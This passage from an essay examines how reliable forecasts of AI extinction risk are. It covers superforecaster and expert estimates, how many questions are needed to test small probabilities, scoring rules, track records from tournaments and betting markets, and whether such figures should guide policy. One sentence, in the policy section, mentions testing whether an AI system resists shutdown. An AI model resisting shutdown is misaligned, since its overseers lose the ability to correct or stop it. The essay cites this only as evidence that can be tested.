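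Lists of published estimates also have a gap because sceptics often decline to give a number. Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called extinction from AI unlikely, but neither gave a figure. The philosopher David Thorstad gave one in five million by 2070 when pressed for a number in 2021. At least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave even lower probabilities for extinction by 2100, so very low estimates are missing mainly from lists of experts' opinions.

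Selection can help explain why one group's median is higher than another's, but not why 88 superforecasters, few of whom had any connection with effective altruism, gave such different estimates.

### How much a median can show

The median of widely spread estimates can still be accurate if people's errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Estimates that agree can also be wrong. As titotal points out, a whole community can settle on the same mistake if a well-known thinker says 5% and others treat that as the sensible answer.

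Statistical confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they leave out any error that the forecasters share. For the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom. That interval indicates how much the median might change if the institute recruited other superforecasters like these.

When two groups' estimates differ, the gap sets a minimum error for at least one of them. The AI experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of √8 (nearly three) or more. For the two groups in the 2023 project, the same calculation gives a factor of 13.

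A panel's median estimate also hides how much its members think they know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Even if everyone on a panel knew the same facts about the die, the panel might answer 17% or 67% depending on how it understood the question. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, not from chance.

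Above all, the median depends on who is in the group. At the end of the 2023 project, the highest forecast from a sceptic was 2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 2.4%. The median of all 22 forecasts was therefore 2.2%, a figure no participant had given. With one more sceptic it would have been 2% or less, and with a few more concerned participants it could have been 10%.

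## Could a track record ever show who is right about small risks?

A panel's figure depends heavily on its members, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasting records can't show whose estimate of extinction risk from AI to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first might be slightly better at everyday questions but still overestimate rare events ten-thousandfold.

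### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one in a million chance. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each must make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

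The numbers are so large because G goes wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then not by much. If ε is G's floor (here 0.01), F's expected lead per event is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score, or 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck typically moves a forecaster's score on one event by about 0.5 and 0.2. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the number of events has to be:

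N = 1.645² × (variance of the score difference) / (expected score difference)²

When F and G forecast different events, the variance of the difference in their scores includes both forecasters' luck. The formula then gives about 2 billion events for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers are lower because they kept only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and dropped the constants, so they understate how many events their own set-up requires.

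But tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so luck would affect the difference between their scores only on the remaining 1%. The variance of that difference falls to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, which makes N about 10.8/ε², and to about ε⁴/3 under the Brier score, which makes N about 8.1/ε².

| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
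|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's count | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row leaves out the questions on which F and G agree, since these don't help tell them apart. The formula is only approximate in that row, because about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A more exact calculation raises the logarithmic figures in the last two rows by about a quarter, to roughly 140,000 and 1,400.

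When both forecasters answer the same questions, the Brier score is surprisingly good at showing who is right about small risks. Being right about small probabilities barely improves F's score, but luck on those questions barely changes it either. The score can therefore be fairly good evidence of who was careful, even though it gives forecasters little incentive to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary record wouldn't reveal G's habit, because in a tournament of 200 such questions, only about two would have true probabilities below 1%. But their conclusion that this kind of overestimation is "empirically undetectable" is too strong, because an organiser could detect it with a thousand or so well-chosen questions.

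### 1% or 0.1%?

The simplest test uses many independent events that all have the same true probability, either 0.1% or 1%. One forecaster says 0.1% every time and the other says 1%. Each event that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, while each event that does happen favours the higher forecast by a factor of ten.

Suppose a reader begins undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 before believing either forecaster. If the truth is 0.1%, the average gain per question, in the logarithm of the odds, is:

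0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.0067

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the reader needs about 3/0.0067, or 450, questions. If the true probability is 1%, the average gain is 0.0141 per question and about 210 questions are enough.

These are averages, and a single event can change the odds a lot. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none of the 450 events happens, which gives odds of 59 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. One event cuts those odds to about 6 to 1. With 900 questions, the reader has about a 94% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right forecaster, whichever one that is.

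A better scoring method wouldn't help much. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests. Under this theorem, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes. The difference between their logarithmic scores on the same questions measures this.

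The same calculation works for other pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts to tell apart | Questions needed if the lower is right | If the higher is right |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million and 1% | 300 | 36 |
| 0.38% and 3% | 160 | 83 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 450 | 210 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| One in a million and one in 100,000 | 450,000 | 210,000 |

The top row shows the disagreement Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which is one of the easier ones to settle. The next row shows the XPT superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for extinction from AI by 2100. A disagreement is hard to test when both probabilities are low. If two forecasts differ tenfold, a test needs ten times as many questions each time both forecasts fall by a factor of ten.

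### Finding the questions

A test of 450 questions would be a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that separating skill from luck takes around 100 ordinary questions. Getting through that many took nine months in the tournament that first identified superforecasters. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation from the forecasting site Metaculus, gives less reason for optimism, because a forecaster who missed the true probabilities by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

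Those 450 questions must also be independent, but disasters often happen together. Suppose each question is about a different bank, with 50 banks in each of nine countries. If the correlation between outcomes for any two banks in the same country is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 450 questions then provide only about as much information as 76 independent ones. Asking about the same bank every week would add even less.

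The organiser also has to find events whose probabilities fall in the right range, without knowing those probabilities, and then persuade people to think hard about hundreds of questions whose answer is nearly always "no". AI forecasters make part of this easier, since they can answer 100,000 questions, including questions about the past. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests on past questions in many ways, and that a model's test results may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts real events.

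An even bigger problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record is no reason to believe this. As a rough illustration, suppose a long test favours one forecaster by 20 to 1, but there is only a 50% chance that the skill it measures applies to AI. If it doesn't apply, the two forecasters are equally credible on AI. The chance that the winner is also the better guide to AI is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 73%, which is odds of less than 3 to 1. If there is only a 10% chance that the skill applies, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1.

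One way to reduce this doubt is to ask about AI events that might happen sooner. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the evidence favours the worried person's view of cyberattacks by 80 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's by 0.99/0.20, or about 5 to 1. A single question can therefore be as informative as hundreds of questions about rare events, provided that people disagree enough about it.

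But it wouldn't settle the argument about extinction. In Hickman's example, the sceptic responds to the attack by raising their estimate tenfold, to one in a thousand. That figure is wrong, because the sceptic started at one in a million and a tenfold increase would make it one in 100,000. The sceptic would have been badly wrong about the attack, but with the corrected figure would still put the risk of extinction about 10,000 times lower than the other person, who moves to 10.2%.

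### Does the logarithmic score reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes forecasts up. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving a low probability to an event that then happens, so they conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one near the top of that range.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds that the logarithmic score penalises errors towards more uncertainty less than equal errors towards less uncertainty, while the Brier score penalises both equally. For a small risk, a more uncertain forecast is a higher probability. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the expected penalty if the true probability is 1%.

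| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
| 1.9% | 0.0026 | 0.000081 |
| 10% | 0.0713 | 0.0081 |

If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% are both off by 0.9 percentage points. The Brier score penalises them equally, but the expected penalty under the logarithmic score is more than five times as large for the low forecast. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both off by a factor of ten, and in that case the high forecast gets about five times the logarithmic penalty. People who disagree about AI risk usually differ by factors, so the logarithmic score often penalises the high forecast more, the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, but this matters mainly for forecasts very close to zero. A forecaster would have to say about 1 in 340,000 to expect as large a penalty as someone who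 said 10%.

Being unsure doesn't make it worthwhile to exaggerate either. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Under either score, the best report is the mean, 0.505%, and reporting 1% would make the expected score worse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the mean is the best report, though they suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". But if the forecaster faced many such questions and was right that the two values were equally likely, about one event in 200 would happen, so 0.505% is an honest forecast.

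The logarithmic score's severe penalty for tiny probabilities can also be useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this score when an organiser cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it makes forecasters think carefully before giving such low numbers.

Forecasters may care about something other than their expected score, though. Someone who believes the risk is 1% but mainly wants to beat a rival on one question has a reason to say 0.1%, because they think that forecast has a 99% chance of scoring slightly better. Forecasts of extinction can only ever be scored if it doesn't happen, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best.

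If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters are tempted to exaggerate the risk instead. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, in which "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were deliberately much too high. The ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that these forecasters aren't penalized for exaggerating until a disaster happens, because nobody checks their forecasts before then.

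People can also punish forecasters unfairly for a disaster they didn't predict. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. A fair test of anyone's warnings about AI would also have to count the years without a catastrophe.

### Forecasts of extremes

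Some forecasts concern the size of a disaster as well as whether it happens. For example, a forecaster might give a probability for every possible death toll from AI accidents next year. Statisticians call the part of the forecast that covers the largest values the tail, and scores are a particularly poor measure of its accuracy.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a forecast with a badly wrong tail can score almost as well as the correct forecast under any proper scoring rule (one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe). The proof mixes a little of a very different forecast into the correct one. Suppose the true chance of more than a billion deaths is one in a billion, and a pessimist puts it at 10%. A forecast that gives 99.99% weight to the correct forecast and 0.01% to the pessimist's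 puts the chance at about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet its expected logarithmic score is worse than the correct forecast's by at most about 0.0001 per forecast. Giving the pessimist less weight shrinks that gap further, but the forecast can still be wrong by an enormous factor far enough into the tail.

Using several scoring rules at once doesn't solve the problem, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show. They propose checking the tail directly, in two ways. One check covers how often extremes occur:

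Occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above a threshold) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it)

A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes two checks as the threshold for a severe event rises. The first compares the number of severe events with the number forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities for severe floods add up to 4 and 12 happen, the ratio of actual to expected floods is 3 and the forecasts were too low. The second check compares how severe those events were with what was forecast. If the forecasts imply that half of severe floods will be more than two metres deep, about half of them should be.

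Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, which used different mathematical curves for rainfall. One method scored about 1% better overall but gave too little probability to extreme rain. The other was reliable for both ordinary and extreme rain, so someone who looked only at the overall scores would have chosen the wrong method for predicting floods.

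The highest threshold in that study was 15 millimetres of rain in a day, which about 0.5% of past measurements had exceeded. That would be roughly 400 cases in a data set of that size. There are no cases of AI catastrophe. Researchers could check forecasts of AI accidents that kill 50 or 1,000 people, but a forecaster could do well on those and still be wrong by a factor of thousands about the probability of an accident that kills 800 million.

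The occurrence check can show that a forecast is too high even if nothing happens. When a forecaster's probabilities for independent events add up to 3, they imply only about a 5% chance that none happens. Someone who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% a year would reach that total after 300 years without one. At 0.08% a year, about the rate that the LEAP experts' forecasts imply, it would take 3,750 years.

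## What do existing forecasting records show?

AI forecasting records are far too short to test small probabilities of catastrophe directly. The most relevant record comes from the XPT, because the people who estimated the risk of AI catastrophe there spent the same five months also forecasting events due within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of those short-term questions had known outcomes.

### Four surprises about AI

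In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI models also beat expectations on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI achieved.

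| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The evidence would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

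But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 10% chance of a surge in AI progress, and thought each result had a 90% chance with the surge and a 1% chance without it. The forecaster should then have given each result a probability of 9.9%, almost exactly the superforecasters' average. Four independent events with that probability would all happen about once in 10,000 tries, but with the surge as a shared cause, all four results would happen about once in 15.

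The four surprises together are therefore little more evidence than one. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The results are still some evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, and good evidence that both groups underestimated its speed.

The table provides much less evidence about calibration at small probabilities, because only one of its eight forecasts was below 5%. Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. If a perfectly calibrated group gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 59% chance of at least one happening. Anyone who searches a tournament for its worst forecast will usually find a large error.

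The surprises were also all about what AI can do, not whether it would hurt anyone. Much faster AI progress would by itself raise the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction only about fourfold, and the Olympiad doesn't show whether their other judgements were right.

### The rest of the tournament

Superforecasters made smaller errors than domain experts on two questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology but underestimated progress in AI, so forecasters do not always underestimate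 technological change.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

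Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

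The success of the no-change rule shouldn't reassure anyone about AI, because a rule that never predicts a catastrophe will score well in every tournament until a catastrophe happens. It would have done well on pandemics in 2018 and on banking crises in 2006.

The institute had hoped to find out whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This accuracy measure differs from the one discussed earlier, in which participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk.

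A weak relationship could have gone undetected. With at most 169 participants, chance would often produce correlations as large as 0.15 in either direction. Thirty-eight questions are also well short of the hundred or so needed to separate skill from luck, and a noisy measure of skill makes any real correlation look smaller. But the result rules out the strong relationship a reader would need to dismiss one side as bad forecasters.

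More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 and so do little to settle the disagreement.

### A million-dollar problem

A newer forecast to check comes from the LEAP panel, which predicted in August and September 2025 when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The LEAP experts' median forecast was a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

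About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, after working for 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that another AI model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous result, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof-checking programs.

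Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect this either. In November 2025 they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance that an AI working independently would do it before 2030, and their median date was December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which explains some of the nine-year gap between the proof and their median date, but surely not all of it.

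Some LEAP panelists explained their low forecasts by pointing out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, about 1 in 175 per problem per year, there is roughly a 17% chance that anybody would solve one of the other six by the end of 2030. The chance falls to around 4% if the count starts when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average. Other panelists thought that AI would need an entirely new design to have the required ideas. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

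Many of the panelists with higher forecasts relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His timing was off by only a couple of months, though a rival company solved the problem. In this case, a remark by an interested party was a better guide than the base rate. This is relevant when sceptics of AI risk appeal to base rates, but one case can't show that company heads are generally reliable.

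Some of the low forecasts may still turn out to be correct because of the question's resolution rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* shows that the question depends on the Clay Institute reporting a solution and resolves to "no" without credible reports of one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, checked the institute's rules and found that it waits at least two years after publication. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

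A proof published in late 2026 could satisfy the rules in late 2028 at the earliest. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the one problem people had already solved, and a similar delay would put the next award in about 2033. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve to "no", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Anyone who used that answer to check calibration would rightly count Mayland's 2% as a success but would also credit panelists who thought AI couldn't do the mathematics.

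If we ignore the detailed conditions, the result favours the quarter of experts who gave at least 50% for 2030 over the quarter who gave 10% or less, by at least 5 to 1. This is another sign that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. But 10% and 20% are not very small probabilities, and the result probably has much the same cause as the Olympiad surprise, so it adds little to what we know about forecasts below 5%.

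Forecasts of AGI suggest a similar error, although none has resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. For example, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Well-calibrated forecasts should sometimes move later too. Sarma and colleagues also list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them the people who estimate AI risk can't yet learn much from their mistakes.

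### Larger records from politics and betting

Much bigger records exist on other subjects. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He and others later ran the Good Judgment Project, whose participants forecast world events in a tournament for US intelligence agencies. The project called its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed the project's forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

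Gambling provides even more data. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses ten years of American horse races. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) studies Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The table gives each record's size and the lowest probabilities it can test.

| Record | Size | Lowest forecasts |
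|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | Over 82,000 forecasts | 0%, or "impossible" |
| Good Judgment Project | 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions | 0% and 1%, with nothing between |
| Metaculus, in the comparison of averages | About 850 questions | 1% |
| American horse races | 6.4 million starts | Odds of 100 to 1 or longer |
| Kalshi | Over 300,000 contracts | About 1 cent, or 1% |

The most alarming result is Tetlock's finding that events experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. If that error rate applied to AI, the XPT participants who gave extinction a probability of zero would have little reason for confidence.

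But Tetlock's questions were very different from questions about catastrophe. A typical one offered three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, growing more slowly or continuing much as before. Someone who picked one of the three at random and called it impossible would be wrong about a third of the time. The experts were wrong 15% of the time when they called an outcome impossible. That is a poor record, but it doesn't mean that 15% of all the disasters people dismiss will happen. If an expert rules out an asteroid destroying the Earth this year, for example, it doesn't follow that the chance is 15%.

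The Good Judgment Project's forecasters did much better, and its superforecasters were well calibrated over the probability scale as a whole. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the forecasters' exact numbers were informative by rounding them into a few broad categories, much as an analyst does by writing "unlikely" instead of "4%". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. Precision helped across the scale, but most for probabilities near 0% or 100%.

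This result suggests that people can distinguish small probabilities, but the test was fairly easy. If seven categories divide the scale equally, the lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, with a midpoint of about 7%. Rounding a correct forecast of 1% up to 7% adds 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, about 44 times as much as confusing 0.1% with 1%. The study therefore shows that good forecasters can tell a 1% chance from a 7% chance, but not whether they can tell 1% from 0.1%, because participants answered in whole percentages.

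The number of forecasts is also misleading. The 888,328 forecasts covered only 380 questions, an average of more than 2,300 per question. If a coup that everybody considered unlikely took place, thousands of low forecasts would be wrong at once. For checking calibration, the record is therefore closer to 380 observations than to 900,000, and only some of the questions were about unlikely events.

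There is also limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes. The XPT's AI results don't strengthen that evidence.

Metaculus didn't accept forecasts below 1% for most of its history, and later lowered the limit to 0.1%. PredictionBook, a website where people recorded predictions, used whole percentages. So neither site has a record of forecasts as low as one in a million.

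Even perfect calibration at the bottom of such a scale would prove little about any single estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 events, half of which have a true probability of 0.01% and half 1.99%. About ten should happen, as the forecasts imply, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated while overestimating half of the risks a hundredfold. Calibration at 1% shows that the forecasts are right on average, but not that a particular estimate for AI catastrophe is right.

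### Why long shots cost too much

Gamblers make the opposite error to Tetlock's experts by overpaying for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In the American races, bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, compared with about 23% for random bets and 5.5% for bets on the favourite.

At exactly 100 to 1, a winning $1 bet returns $101 including the stake. Gamblers who lose 61% on average get back 39 cents per dollar, so such a horse would win about 0.39% of the time. The odds imply 1%, or about 0.76% after allowing for the average loss of 23%. Gamblers therefore overestimated these horses' chances about twofold. This error is small compared with the gaps between forecasts of AI extinction, and gamblers bet on thousands of similar races and learn each result within minutes.

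The bias on Kalshi is similar. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At a price of 5 cents, a 60% loss would mean the event happened about 2% of the time, so someone who read the price as a probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of 2.5.

Prediction market prices are especially unreliable for distant events. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a market closed but showed a clear longshot bias earlier. One reason is that correcting a small error over a long period doesn't pay. If a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2100 trades at 1 cent, a trader who is certain that it won't happen can bet 99 cents against it to earn 1 cent after 74 years. Almost any savings account would pay more, so the price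 could stay at 1% even if every trader thought the true figure was one in a million.

These records therefore don't provide a standard adjustment for small AI estimates. The record of Tetlock's experts would be a reason to raise such an estimate, while that of the betting markets would be a reason to lower it. The direction of the error depends on who is forecasting, what they gain from it and how the scale is designed. When engineers' estimates have been tested for long enough, as with the Space Shuttle, even people in the same organisation were wrong by very different amounts.

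### AI forecasters

AI models might eventually provide a better record, and their forecasting has improved quickly. Metaculus has run contests between AI bots and professional forecasters since 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval for each score.

| Period | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
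| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Each score is 100 times the difference between the bots' and the professionals' logarithmic scores, so −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the four periods. By 2026, however, the AI forecasters had caught up on traditional questions, as Alexander reported.

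Some papers made this claim much earlier, but they tested models on past events, and models can have access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept these tests as conclusive. ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasters by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

Neither kind of contest was designed to test very small probabilities. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which barely penalizes errors in that range. No AI system seems to have a published record of forecasts at 0.1% or 0.01% checked against enough real events to be informative.

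Researchers could build such a record faster for AI systems than for people. They could ask a model to estimate the chance that each dam, bank and power station in a large database will fail within a year, then count the failures a year later. This would show whether failures the model gave a 0.1% chance actually happened about 1% of the time, but not whether the four leading models' median forecast of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within 12 months was right.

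## Should figures this uncertain guide policy?

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can build the track record needed to check a 0.1% forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of extinction risk should play no part in those decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify, but not to researchers collecting the estimates or companies using them privately.

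### What a government owes the public

A law needs a justification that a published forecast doesn't, because people can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, for example, it would owe the people who lose out a reason, and a panel's median estimate of the risk would not count as one.

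A forecaster can justify a probability by citing past cases, deriving it from a theory or relying on their own judgement. Past cases work well for car insurance, where comparing a driver with a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. They work less well for politics. In 2015, forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

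Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but thousands of smaller impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as size increases. Researchers also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

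The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody.

This is a fair description of the overall estimates, but parts of an estimate can be better supported than the whole. Testers can find out whether an AI system resists shutdown, and anyone can examine Carlsmith's reasons for each premise. A government could cite that evidence to explain a policy without relying on his overall estimate of 5%.

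### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates exaggerate the risk. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who agree. Within the AI safety community, a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters have ties to effective altruism. In any future tournament with reciprocal scoring, participants could start from the medians that the XPT published.

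The evidence for these biases is mixed. Few of the XPT's superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, so those ties can't explain much of their median estimate. Immersion in the safety community can't explain the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because respondents who had barely thought about AI risk gave the same median. Their choice of career might explain it, since everyone surveyed had chosen to work on AI.

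A footnote to the essay sets aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom are the ones citing high estimates and so must answer doubts about upward bias. That is a defensible rule for deciding who must justify a law, but correcting only for upward errors produces risk estimates that are too low.

### The case for using numbers anyway

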